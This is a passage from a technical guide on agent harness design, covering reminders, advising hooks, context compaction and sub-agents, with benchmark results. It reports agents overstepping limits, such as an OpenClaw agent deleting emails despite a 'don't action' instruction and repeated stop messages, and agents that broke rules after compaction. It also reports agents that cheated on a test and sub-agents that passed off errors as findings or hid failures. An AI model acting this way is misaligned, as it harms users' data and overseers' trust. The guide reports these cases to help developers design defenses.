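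Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the documentation for a feature that lets a cheaper model consult a stronger one, reports the effect of a single reminder. If the cheaper model had not consulted the stronger one in its first turn, the harness added a user message suggesting that it do so. The reminder raised success by about 7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, made no measurable difference for Sonnet models and slightly lowered success for Opus models. On tasks where the model normally waited until turn 7 or later to consult the stronger one, a reminder before turn 2 was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points, probably because the model did so before it had enough information about the problem.

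A reminder is also too weak to stop an agent stuck in a loop. If the same tool call with the same arguments appears three times among the last 20 calls, OpenDev skips the call and adds a warning. If the agent then repeats the call, OpenDev pauses the run and lets the user decide whether to continue.

### Instructions that models remember but don't follow

An instruction can be harder to follow when the prompt also contains other tasks. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, added tasks such as math problems to prompts that contained a formatting rule. Three models followed the rule in 86 to 89% of the original prompts, but in only 67 to 72% when they also had to solve five problems.

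Compliance fell most for instructions that apply at the end of a response. With one added problem, compliance with a required closing phrase fell by 50 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and by 17 points for both o4-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. Compliance with bans on certain words did not decline in any of the models. According to Mittal, this is because a ban applies to every word the model writes, while a closing phrase comes only after everything else is done. The test used only six prompts for each kind of rule, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact sizes of the drops.

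Compliance rose to 90–100% when the prompt put the rule first under a heading in capitals and ended with a reminder to follow it. However, these prompts also left out the original writing task. Having less to do may partly explain why the models often complied more than they had without any added task. Attention to format may also reduce accuracy, which was 3 to 11 points lower on a single math problem with a rule and a reminder than with neither.

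These were single responses rather than agent runs. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) tested whether models kept following a rule given at the start of a conversation. Seven models each answered 125 questions, asked between 3 and 12 turns into the conversations. An answer passed only if it both addressed the question and followed the rule. Pass rates ranged from 62.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

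After each of the 79 failures, the researchers asked the model to state the rule in a separate copy of the conversation. It could do so in 70 cases (88.6%). Gemini accounted for 47 of the failures, but the share was still 84.4% without it. An agent that can state its instructions may therefore still not follow them.

Restating the rule before the model answered recovered 62% of the lost compliance and used 13% more tokens. But when the user had changed the rule and the harness kept repeating the old version, the models followed the old version in 74.3% of cases. Updating the stored rule reduced this to zero. The harness should therefore write each reminder from the current state of the case. For example, if a shop's customer decides to exchange an item instead of returning it, a reminder to complete the refund would do harm.

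In another test of six models, compliance with numerical, format and logical rules was 94.4% after 12 turns and 90.3% after 50. At 50 turns, the models could still state every numerical rule but followed only 79.2% of them. All five numerical-rule failures involved counting something in the response. Code can count words or bullet points exactly, so checking the finished response is more useful for these rules than another reminder.

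### Training an agent to act as if reminded

Reminders take up context, and someone has to write the code that triggers them. Luo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *OPRD*, trained coding agents to behave as if they had received reminders. The method, On-Policy Reminder Distillation, works like this:

1. The agent attempts a task without reminders, and tests show whether it succeeded.
2. If it succeeded, training makes the same choices more likely.
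3. If it failed, the system writes reminders based on the run and the test results. Some apply to the whole run, while others apply only to the decision after a particular tool result.
4. A second copy of the model, the teacher, rereads the failed run with the reminders added. Training then moves the agent's choices toward the teacher's.

For each token in a failed run, training reduces the difference

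$$D_{KL}\big(\pi_{agent}(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,\pi_{teacher}(\cdot \mid h, r)\big)$$

Here $h$ is the run so far and $r$ is the reminders. $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and it is zero when the agent's probabilities are the same as the teacher's with the reminders.

The table shows the average share of tasks solved on three coding benchmarks, always without reminders during the test:

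| Training | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 36.6% | 44.4% |
| Successful coding runs | 39.3% | 47.9% |
| The above, plus examples of following reminders | 41.6% | 50.5% |
| The above, plus OPRD | 47.9% | 55.9% |

OPRD itself therefore accounts for 6.3 of the smaller model's 11.3 points. On a separate set of 200 tasks, the full training reduced process errors, such as ignoring a tool's error message, from 446 to 222.

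The study also tested reminders during the run, which raised the original small model's average from 36.6% to 39.2%. That model acted on only 45.8% of the reminders. After training on examples of following reminders, it acted on 77.1%, and reminders of both kinds then added 4.9 points. How much a reminder helps depends heavily on the model.

Training this way requires access to the model's weights and thousands of tasks with automatic tests. It suits habits that every coding agent needs, such as reading error messages. A rule that may change every few months, such as a shop's refund policy, is much easier to update by editing a reminder than by retraining the model.

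### Hooks that advise, and the Strands test

An advising hook checks a particular decision before it takes effect. According to the Strands Agents documentation, a hook that runs before a tool call can let the call proceed, cancel it and return guidance, or pause for human input. After the model responds, a hook can accept the text, or discard it and have the model try again with feedback. Like the blocking hooks in the previous section, an advising hook can stop a call, but it also gives the agent guidance on how to correct it.

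The test of the library assistant compared this approach with four others. Besides the order of steps and the 30-day limit, the rules required the correct card number and a positive tone. If the assistant tried to renew a book without checking its status, a hook canceled the call and sent the assistant an instruction to check first. The hook could do this reliably because the harness keeps a log of every tool call and its result.

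Strands Agents reports these pass rates and average token counts from 600 runs of each version. The last column is an estimate of the relative cost per run, assuming an output token costs four times as much as an input token.

| Version | Runs passed | Input tokens | Output tokens | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 15.7% | 1,870 | 401 | 0.6 |
| Short summary of the rules | 82.5% | 2,329 | 430 | 0.7 |
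| Detailed written procedure | 99.8% | 9,879 | 459 | 2.0 |
| Hooks | 100% | 3,346 | 598 | 1.0 |
| Fixed workflow | 80.8% | 3,116 | 1,125 | 1.3 |

The written procedure failed in only one run in 600, so in practice it was as reliable as the hooks. The hooks cost about half as much, but prompt caching would narrow the gap because the procedure is the same on every call.

The version with a short summary failed 105 runs. In 43% of these, it never checked the book's status, and in 40% it renewed the book but omitted the confirmation. The omitted confirmations resemble Mittal's closing phrases, because both are due only after the main work is done.

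The 100% result came from advice combined with a rule outside the agent that enforced the 30-day limit and a second model that judged the tone of each message. The renewal hooks were also stricter than "advice" suggests, because they would have canceled the same call again if the agent had ignored the guidance and repeated it.

The hooks' developers ran the test themselves. Even after 600 successes, the true failure rate on the six scenarios could be as high as about 0.5%. The test also cannot show how hooks perform on rules that are hard to check, such as whether a customer's story justifies an exception, or on mistakes nobody anticipated. The results are good evidence for using hooks when a rule depends on facts in the log, such as which calls came first or whether two numbers match.

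### Choosing a model for each stage

A developer can also change which model does the work. OpenDev lets the user assign a different model to each of five roles: acting, thinking without tools, criticizing that thinking, reading images and summarizing old history. If the user doesn't choose a model for summaries, for example, the acting model writes them. A small, fast model suits summaries, while thinking may justify an expensive one.

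Switching to a cheaper model mid-conversation can cost more than staying with the expensive one. At the 2025 prices in the previous section, rereading 60,000 cached tokens costs about 2 cents. A model at a third of the price would have no cache for this conversation, so reading the same text at $1 per million tokens would cost 6 cents. A cheaper model saves more when it works for many turns or needs only a short extract of the history.

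### Reasoning effort and temperature

Reasoning effort controls how much a model thinks before it answers. OpenDev offers four levels, from off to high, and the high level adds a round of self-criticism. An earlier version criticized every piece of reasoning, which was too slow for routine work. Higher effort is most useful for decisions that affect many later steps, such as diagnosing a bug. But more effort can also lower success, as it did for the checklist agent in the planning section at the largest thinking budget.

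Temperature works by rescaling the scores that the model gives to the possible next tokens. If candidate token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If two candidate tokens have scores that differ by 1, the model picks the higher-scoring one with 73% probability at temperature $T = 1$ and 99.3% at $T = 0.2$. At $T = 0$, it always picks the token with the highest score.

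Two runs at temperature zero can still differ, because computers round numbers as they calculate. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Providers process many customers' requests together, and the number of requests in a group can change the order of the model's additions. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the run then builds on different text. Search results and databases may also have changed between runs.

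Lowering the temperature is also a poor way to make an agent follow rules. When Zhu and Yuan repeated their test on three models at a temperature of 0.7 instead of zero, the results shifted by at most 2.1 points. A model that misunderstands a rule can make the same mistake consistently at temperature zero.

Many reasoning models accept only the default temperature. Anthropic has also removed other controls from recent Claude models. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 reject requests that force a particular tool call. Claude 4.6 and later models also reject requests where the harness has written the start of the response, so Manus's way of choosing a group of tools doesn't work with them. Changing the tool list during a run can cause an error if the conversation contains the model's earlier reasoning, unless the developer allows the provider to discard that reasoning.

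### Letting a cheaper model consult a stronger one

A developer can let a cheap model do the work and call a stronger one for help, instead of choosing a model for each stage in advance. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) describes a trial of this at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Cognition's small, fast model SWE-1.5 could call Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a "smart friend" whenever a problem seemed difficult.

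The trial saved money and time, but the quality was disappointing because SWE-1.5 often failed to identify when it needed help or which question to send. Cognition considered requiring at least one consultation per task, or one for every problem of a type known to be difficult, such as conflicting code changes. Its newer model, SWE-1.6, did better, but not as well as Cognition wanted.

The trial also produced some practical advice. The stronger model should get the full context, since the weaker one may leave out something important. Broad questions such as "what should I do?" worked better than narrow ones. If the stronger model needs a file that neither model has read, it should tell the weaker one to read the file and send the question again, rather than guess its contents.

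Consultation worked well when both models were strong. Cognition ran Claude and GPT models together in its product and saw gains on the hardest problems, although Yan gives no figures. The models had different strengths, such as debugging or writing tests, so the working model had to decide which of them was better at a task rather than recognize that a problem was too hard for it.

Anthropic released a similar feature in April 2026. The working model decides when to consult the advisor but doesn't write a question. Instead, the provider sends the advisor the whole conversation, and the advisor returns a short plan or correction, typically 400 to 700 tokens. The working model can still misjudge when to ask, which is why Anthropic tested the reminder described earlier.

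Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) reports that Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 4.6 as its advisor scored 2.7 points higher on a multilingual coding benchmark than Sonnet alone, at 11.9% lower cost per task. The comparison doesn't isolate the advisor's effect, because Sonnet alone used extended thinking, while the version with an advisor had thinking turned off and used a recommended system prompt. The effect was much larger for the weaker Haiku 4.5, whose score on a web research benchmark rose from 19.7% to 41.2%. That was still 29% below Sonnet's score, but each task cost 85% less.

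According to Anthropic, the benefit of an advisor shrinks as the working model approaches the advisor's ability. Cognition's success with two strong models is consistent with this because they came from different companies and had different strengths. A developer can use the baseline tests to compare the pair with each model working alone.

The developer also needs to see when the working model asks for help and what it does with the advice. As an advisor, Opus 5.5 returns encrypted advice that the developer cannot read, while Opus 4.8 returns readable text. In Claude Code, where the feature is experimental, Anthropic describes the agent consulting the advisor before it commits to an approach, when an error keeps recurring, and before it declares the task complete. Code can detect a recurring error or an attempt to finish, so the harness can remind the working model to consult the advisor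 at those moments instead of relying on the weaker model to recognize them.

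## Choosing what history the agent sees

In a long run, history takes up most of the context. The harness can limit this by keeping a full record of the run and building the context from it before each call, as Erik's framework does. In the notation of the first section:

$$L_{t+1} = L_t \oplus (r_t, k_t, x_t, o_t), \qquad c_t = R(L_t)$$

$L_t$ is the record, which only grows, and $R$ is the code that turns it into a context. If $R$ returns the record unchanged, this is the ordinary agent loop. $R$ can also shorten a tool result, leave it out, or replace a hundred steps with a paragraph. In Erik's framework, each tool's definition can specify how its calls and results appear at each stage of the run. A harness could then drop file listings after five turns but keep test results until the end.

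When an agent makes a mistake, the developer needs to know what the model saw. The record alone no longer shows this, so the harness should also log the context of each model call.

### Why long histories hurt

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) cites findings from 2024 and 2025 that models underuse information in the middle of a long context, and that they perform worse as the input grows even when it contains what they need. According to *Slipstream* (2026), agent systems usually shorten the context well before it is full to avoid this decline. Breunig recalls that when context windows grew from about 128,000 tokens to a million in 2024, many developers hoped to put everything in the context and let the model pick out what mattered.

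Breunig distinguishes four ways in which a context can fail. The examples here are from the online shop:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | An error gets into the context, and the model keeps referring to it. | The agent misreads an order date and then rejects every return as late. |
| Distraction | The model focuses so much on a long context that it neglects what it learned in training. | After 40 refunds in a row, the agent treats an exchange as another refund. |
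| Confusion | Irrelevant material makes the answer worse. | An old complaint about a courier affects the reply to a question about sizes. |
| Clash | Parts of the context contradict each other. | An old search result gives a return period of 14 days, but the current policy gives 30. |

Breunig's example of poisoning is Gemini 2.5 Pro's long search for tea in Pokémon. Removing old tool results probably wouldn't have ended the search, because the error was in the model's own text. A summary might even have preserved the search as the next goal.

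Length alone seems to harm newer models less. Salle and colleagues had agents compact their history at different points, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have windows of about a million tokens, scored about the same at every point. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, did worse when it compacted early than when it kept more history. Its score for replicating research papers was about 0.60 when it compacted at 260,000 tokens or later, and 0.38 at 160,000.

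These results come from few runs. The paper-replication test, for example, used three papers, with two runs of each per setting. Long context and frequent compaction could also both do harm, with their effects roughly canceling out. Still, a developer using a recent large model has little reason to shorten a 200,000-token history just because it is long. A high bill or one of Breunig's four failures is a better reason.

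### Five ways to shorten a history

| Method | What happens | What stays available | What the agent can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing | The harness replaces old tool results with a placeholder. | All messages, decisions and tool calls, word for word | The content of old results |
| Compaction | A model summarizes the older history. | The main points, as the summarizer saw them | Exact wording, and anything the summary leaves out |
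| Notes in files | The agent writes down facts and progress as it works. | Whatever it wrote, even in a new context | Anything it didn't think to write down |
| Retrieval | The harness stores old history, and the agent searches it when needed. | The full history, in storage | Anything it doesn't know to look for |
| Full reset | A new context starts with the instructions, the request and a handover note. | The contents of the note | Everything else, including old errors |

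Clearing works best for results that the agent can get again. The agent can easily reread a file, but a web page may have changed since the first visit. The placeholder should leave the tool's name and arguments visible so that the agent can repeat the call. The version that Salle and colleagues tested does this. It keeps the newest 40,000 tokens of results and clears older ones only if that frees at least 20,000 tokens.

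Clearing slows the growth of the context but doesn't stop it, since the agent's reasoning and tool calls still accumulate. Compaction can keep the context below a fixed size. Bui's OpenDev shortens older results in stages as the context fills up, and saves the full conversation to a file.

How much a summary loses depends on the task. Salle and colleagues cite a test in which an agent that compacted its history scored 70.5 on a web research benchmark but only 0.1 on a task whose answer depended on almost every line of the input.

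A coding agent's unfinished work also serves as notes, because it is saved on disk and the agent can reread it after compaction. Salle and colleagues call current benchmarks "compaction-friendly" for this reason. A customer service agent has no such backup. If a customer asks for store credit instead of a refund, that request may exist only in the conversation.

A full reset is useful when the context contains an error that the agent cannot get past, or when a new stage needs little of the old history. (Sub-agents also start with a fresh context, but the main agent keeps its own.) In the shop's database migration, the agent could write this handover note:

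| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | Link each order to a customer ID instead of an email address. |
| Done | Backed up the database, added the new column and filled it for 96% of orders. |
| Checked | The other 4% of orders have no matching account. |
| Assumed | No other program uses the email column. |
| Limits, word for word | "Don't delete any email addresses until we've decided about guest orders." |
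| Next | Ask for a decision on guest orders. |

A note that separates what the agent checked from what it assumed helps prevent context poisoning. In the Pokémon game, "the guard wants tea" would have belonged under "Assumed", where the agent could question it in its next context. A person can also correct the note before the agent continues.

### Clearing compared with summarizing

Summarizing older turns may work no better than clearing their tool results. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025), a study led by JetBrains, compared the two methods on the 500 bug reports of SWE-bench Verified. The agent was SWE-agent, in which tool results made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn. One version kept everything. Another cleared all tool results except those from the last ten turns. A third kept the last ten turns in full and summarized older ones in groups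 of 21.

The table shows the share of bugs solved and the average cost per bug:

| Model | Keep everything | Clear | Summarize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
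| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

Both methods cut the cost by about half in most cases. Only Gemini with thinking had a success rate that changed by more than chance. It succeeded less often with either method, and least often with summaries.

Writing the summaries accounted for up to 7% of the cost of a run. Summaries also tended to make runs longer. With thinking turned off, Gemini averaged 52 turns with summaries and 44 with clearing. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that summaries hide signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop.

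The number of results to keep depends on the harness. Keeping ten turns worked best in SWE-agent but badly in OpenHands, another open-source coding agent. In OpenHands, clearing results worked as well as using summaries only after the researchers raised the number of turns to 58. They think ten turns contain less useful information there because OpenHands keeps failed attempts that SWE-agent deletes.

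In a smaller test on 50 bugs, clearing first and summarizing only after 43 turns cost 7% less than clearing alone and 11% less than summarizing alone. The same combination with a summary every 21 turns raised the cost. The study's results apply mainly to agents with long tool results, because an agent that mostly exchanges short messages with a customer has little to clear.

The October 2026 tests by Salle and colleagues used stronger models and much longer tasks. They compared the usual method, in which the working model summarizes its own history, with four variations: also clearing old results, saving a full copy to disk, removing the model's reasoning before the summary, and having the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summary. None did measurably better than the usual method, and some did worse:

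- With Haiku's summaries, GPT-5.4 fell from 0.59 to 0.43 on paper replication and GPT-5.3-Codex from 0.38 to 0.18. Claude Opus 4.6 was unaffected.
- With its reasoning removed, GPT-5.4 also fell to 0.43, while the other two models did about as well as before.

A small, fast model can therefore be a poor choice for writing summaries. Developers should have the working model write its own unless their baseline tests show that a cheaper model does as well.

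### Letting the agent decide when to shorten its history

In these comparisons, the harness shortened the history at a fixed point, even if the agent was in the middle of something. *ACM* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026), a paper on "agentic context management", lets the agent decide when to shorten the history and gives it two tools. One has a model summarize the messages since the last summary, and saves the originals in a file under an identifier. The other takes an identifier and a question, and has a model search the original messages for the answer.

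They tested this with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on two web research benchmarks and SWE-bench Verified:

| Version | BrowseComp-Plus | DeepSearchQA | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 57.0% | 36.7% | 48.9% |
| Summarize at a fixed threshold | 61.4% | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| The two tools, without training | 63.5% | 40.5% | 50.8% |
| The two tools, with training | 72.7% | 42.5% | 53.0% |

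The tools alone added only 2 to 3 points over summaries at a fixed threshold, or about three more correct answers on the 150 questions from BrowseComp-Plus. Training made a larger difference on that benchmark. A stronger model reviewed the agent's runs and marked where the agent should have shortened its history, for example because it was repeating itself, and where it had done so too soon. The agent then trained from those points.

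The trained agent's context peaked at 54,000 tokens on BrowseComp-Plus, compared with 63,000 when it kept everything. But it made 46 tool calls per question instead of 20, so it wasn't necessarily cheaper to run.

GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, almost never used either tool, so a developer who gives these tools to an untrained model should also keep an automatic trigger. Li and colleagues call their method lossless because the original messages stay in storage, but the agent still has to realize that something is missing. In Salle and colleagues' tests, a full copy on disk brought no measurable gain, and GPT-5.3-Codex's paper replication score dropped from 0.38 to about 0.24.

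### What keeping and clearing cost

Suppose a run makes 100 calls, starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, and adds a 2,000-token tool result after each call. If the harness keeps everything, the calls together process

$$\sum_{i=0}^{99}(10{,}000 + 2{,}000\,i) = 10.9 \text{ million tokens}$$

If it keeps only the last ten results, no call reads more than 30,000 tokens, and the total is 2.89 million.

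The smaller total can still cost more because of the prompt cache. When the harness clears the oldest result before every call, the context changes right after the first 10,000 tokens, and the provider charges full price for the remaining 20,000. This happens on 89 of the 100 calls.

Clearing in batches avoids most of this cost. The harness lets 30 results build up, and when another arrives, it clears all but the latest ten. It then has to rebuild the cache only four times. The last two columns give the cost as an equivalent number of full-price tokens:

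| Policy | Tokens processed | Cost if cached tokens are a tenth of full price | Cost if they are a fortieth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 10.9 million | 1.28 million | 0.48 million |
| Keep the last 10 results | 2.89 million | 1.92 million | 1.84 million |
| Clear from 30 results to 10 | 4.60 million | 0.71 million | 0.39 million |

This calculation leaves out the model's output, the placeholders and any fee for writing to the cache. It also assumes the cache never expires between calls.

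Real models are priced at both discounts. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra and $1 per million for cached ones. Writing to the cache costs $12.50 per million, which makes frequent clearing even more expensive. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million for cached ones. At those prices, the run would cost about $3.80 if the harness kept everything, $14.70 if it cleared at every call and $3.10 if it cleared in batches.

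At Fable's prices, batch clearing saves only about 70 cents on this run, which is hardly worth the risk of removing something the agent needs. Clearing can save more on longer runs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists double rates for input and cached tokens once a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, a length this run would pass at its 133rd call if it kept everything.

### When compaction removes a limit

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to suggest which emails to archive or delete. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue quotes the instruction "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails anyway and continued despite several messages telling it to stop. Yue had to run to the computer that hosted it.

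Yue says the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost the instruction. The same setup had worked for weeks in a test inbox, according to *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026).

Yue described the incident first-hand, but the cause is her own diagnosis. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had deleted the agent's "be proactive" instructions beforehand and was unsure whether any remained. The extent of the damage is also unclear. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete emails.

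An experiment makes Yue's explanation plausible. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a similar task and limit to an agent using the open model gpt-oss-120b, and compacted its history at 100,000 tokens. A scripted message then told the agent to continue but did not authorize any deletion. Across 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before compaction, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions (37%) in which the summary omitted the limit, and in 2 of the 25 (8%) in which the summary kept it.

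Two more studies found that the harm comes from losing the rule, not from shortening the context. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents never overstepped their limits when the compacted context included those limits, but did so in 87% of runs when it omitted them. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models on nine tasks with rules such as never emailing anyone outside the company. The models broke no rules while the rules were in the context, but broke them in 30% of runs after compaction.

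The model that writes the summary can matter more than the one that acts on it. In Chen's tests, GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs with its own summaries but in 53% with summaries by DeepSeek. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points when company rules were lost, but by only 6 points for general safety norms. Models learn in training not to reveal a customer's social security number, but a company's spending limit appears only in the context.

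Chen's summaries were deliberately very short, so the rates are probably higher than in normal use. When Chen reduced the word limit from 300 to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%.

Stronger models also drop rules when they summarize. In one of the benchmarks used by Salle and colleagues, the agent had to rebuild a program under three rules: it could not copy the original, use the internet or derive its code from the original. The first summary dropped an average of 0.92 rules and the tenth dropped 1.93, because each summary built on the one before. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51. The models dropped these rules even though they had been explicitly prompted to include constraints that should persist.

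Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions. Summaries lost 6% of the users' instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. This is probably because the agent can continue the task without knowing these constraints, so a summary that focuses on the next steps leaves them out.

Lost rules don't explain every violation, however. In the program-rebuilding test, agents that cheated had started before the first compaction.

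### Pinning limits outside the summary

A rule is safest in text that the harness never summarizes during compaction. When Chen put a rule in a system message that survived compaction, compaction caused no additional violations. Compaction raised violations by 50 points when the same rule was a user's instruction, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it was part of a tool result. Developers should put their own rules in the system prompt and make sure their harness preserves it.

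Limits that users set during the run need another place. Suppose a customer tells the shop's agent, "Don't change the delivery address until I confirm it." The harness can pin this limit as follows:

1. After each customer message, a small model checks whether it contains a lasting limit. If it does, the harness saves the exact words in a separate list.
2. When the context gets too long, the working model summarizes the older history as usual.
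3. The harness builds the new context from the system prompt, the summary, the list of limits and the most recent turns.
4. Before the next call, code checks that every item on the list is in the context.
5. If the customer withdraws or changes a limit, the harness updates the list.

The harness needs to add the list to the context only when it compacts the history, because the customer's own message stays in the context until then. Compaction already changes the cached text, so pinning the list at that point doesn't lose any more of the caching discount.

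Wang and colleagues tested a list like this, using a 9-billion-parameter model that read only the user's messages. The list kept 90% to 95% of limits, while the summaries they tested kept 17% on average. Compliance rose from about 54% to 93–96% on two-choice questions, where guessing would score 50%. In Chen's test, pinning the rules reduced violations from 30% to zero and took about 47 tokens.

As described, the list in Wang and colleagues' test only grows, so a developer who copies it has to add a step that removes limits the customer has withdrawn. Otherwise, the agent may keep following them, as models did with outdated reminders in the previous section.

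People who use a ready-made agent usually cannot change how it compacts its history, but they can repeat a limit late in a session and call it important. In the same study, both steps made summaries more likely to keep the limit, though not reliably.

A pinned limit is still only text, and the agent may not follow it. When Wang and colleagues repeated the limit right after compaction in the inbox test, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. The harness should therefore check for approval before allowing a deletion. It should also handle the stop command, because an agent can ignore a message in the conversation, as Yue's did.

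## Handing parts of the task to sub-agents

Clearing and compaction remove text already in the agent's context. A sub-agent keeps most of that text from entering the main context, because it reads in its own context and returns only its result.

Anthropic gives the example of a support agent that must look up an order before it diagnoses a faulty product. The lookup returns more than 2,000 tokens of order details, past purchases and shipping information, all of which stay in the context while the agent works on the fault. If a sub-agent does the lookup, it reads all of this and passes on only the 50 to 100 tokens the main agent needs, such as the order's status and date.

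This does more to keep the model focused than to save money. Suppose the sub-agent has 500 tokens of instructions and makes two calls, and cached input costs a tenth of the full price. Delegation then lowers the input cost only if the main agent makes at least seven more calls. A tool that returned just the status and date would cost even less. The shop needs a sub-agent only if picking out the relevant details takes judgment, for example when the customer may have described the same fault in earlier complaints.

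### One delegation, step by step

The online shop's database migration includes a bigger job. The agent's handover note in the previous section lists an assumption that no other program uses the email column of the orders table. Checking this means reading dozens of files, but the main agent needs only a list of the places where the column appears. The steps below follow Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the documentation for this feature in Claude Code:

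1. The main agent calls the delegation tool. Its arguments are the type of sub-agent, here a read-only searcher, and a brief that describes the job.
2. The harness creates a fresh context with the sub-agent's own system prompt and the brief. Most types of sub-agent also get the project's context file. None of them sees the conversation so far, the files that the main agent has read or the skills it has loaded. (A fork, which copies the conversation, is a branch, and the next section covers it.)
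3. The harness gives the sub-agent only the tools on its list, in this case for searching and reading files, and sets a maximum number of turns.
4. The sub-agent runs its own loop. It searches for the column's name, opens 40 files and follows up a sales report that builds its database query from several pieces. By the end, its context might hold 60,000 tokens.
5. The sub-agent writes a final message that lists five uses of the column. The harness returns this message as the result of the main agent's tool call and keeps the rest in a separate log.
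6. The main agent continues with about 300 more tokens in its context.

The two agents exchange only the brief and the final message, so anything one leaves out doesn't reach the other.

Claude Code's built-in search and planning sub-agents skip the context file, so the brief has to include any rule the search depends on, such as "ignore the vendor/ directory". A sub-agent set to ask for permission won't ask if the main session already accepts edits automatically. In earlier versions of Claude Code, a sub-agent that was stopped by a server error could return the error text as if it were a finding. Developers who build a harness should have it label the result of any interrupted run as incomplete.

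### Writing the brief

The main agent normally writes the brief, but the developer can tell it which parts to include. For the column search, a good brief might be:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | Which code reads or writes the email column of the orders table? |
| Reason | The shop will delete this column, so any use you miss could break a program. |
| Input | Search the folders "shop", "reports" and "warehouse". The database calls the column "email", and the code often calls it "buyerEmail". |
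| Limits | Read only. Do not fix anything. Ignore the customers table, which has its own email column. |
| Output | One line per use, with the file, the line number and whether it reads or writes. Then list any file you could not open. |
| Stop | Stop when you have searched all three folders for both names, or after 60 tool calls. If you stop early, list the folders that remain. |

Exact names are the most important details to include in a brief. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can build agents, a lead agent passed the coding to a sub-agent. In 29 of 292 builds, the lead agent had the name of a required data field but left it out of every brief it sent before the sub-agent wrote the code. In one case, the program had to review a contract that arrived in a field called "file_data". The sub-agent guessed "content", "data" and "b64", so the program never read the contract.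 On compliance tasks, builds with such an omission averaged a score of 0.18, compared with 0.44 for the others. The lead agent's instructions told it to include relevant context, but that instruction was evidently too general.

The list of unopened files addresses a problem reported in *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of search agents. A sub-agent could not open a web page because the site barred automated visitors. It didn't report this, and the lead agent kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. Lead agents also packed several subtasks into one brief, which made the sub-agent's job harder, so the column search is limited to one question.

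The limit on tool calls keeps the sub-agent from searching forever. *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes how early versions of Anthropic's system started 50 sub-agents for simple questions and searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist. Anthropic then listed typical amounts of effort in the lead agent's prompt: one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four sub-agents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten sub-agents for complex research.

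A brief can also be too detailed. Yan reports that agents managing other agents at Cognition tended to prescribe too much, which backfired when the managing agent didn't know the code well. The brief above names the folders but lets the sub-agent choose how to search. The main agent decides whether to delete the column. In *SearchSwarm*, a 2026 research system, the main agent likewise keeps the core judgments, and it requires sub-agents to cite their sources.

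### The dispute between Cognition and Anthropic

In June 2025, the makers of two well-known agents published seemingly opposite advice a day apart. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) recommended a single agent with one continuous context, and compaction for very long tasks. Its example is a job to copy the game Flappy Bird, split between two sub-agents. One misunderstands its task and builds a background that resembles Super Mario Bros., while the other builds a bird that doesn't match it. Giving both the full history would prevent the misunderstanding, but they could still choose different visual styles because neither sees what the other is doing. Each action involves small decisions that nobody wrote down, and parallel agents make them separately.

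Anthropic's post describes a research system in which a lead agent sends several sub-agents to search in parallel. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the sub-agents, the system scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on an internal evaluation. For example, it found the board members of all the information technology companies in the S&P 500, while the single agent failed because it searched one company after another.

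The system also used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat and nearly four times as many as a single agent, which may explain much of the gain. In Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, the number of tokens alone accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic did not report how Opus 4 would have done alone with four times the tokens.

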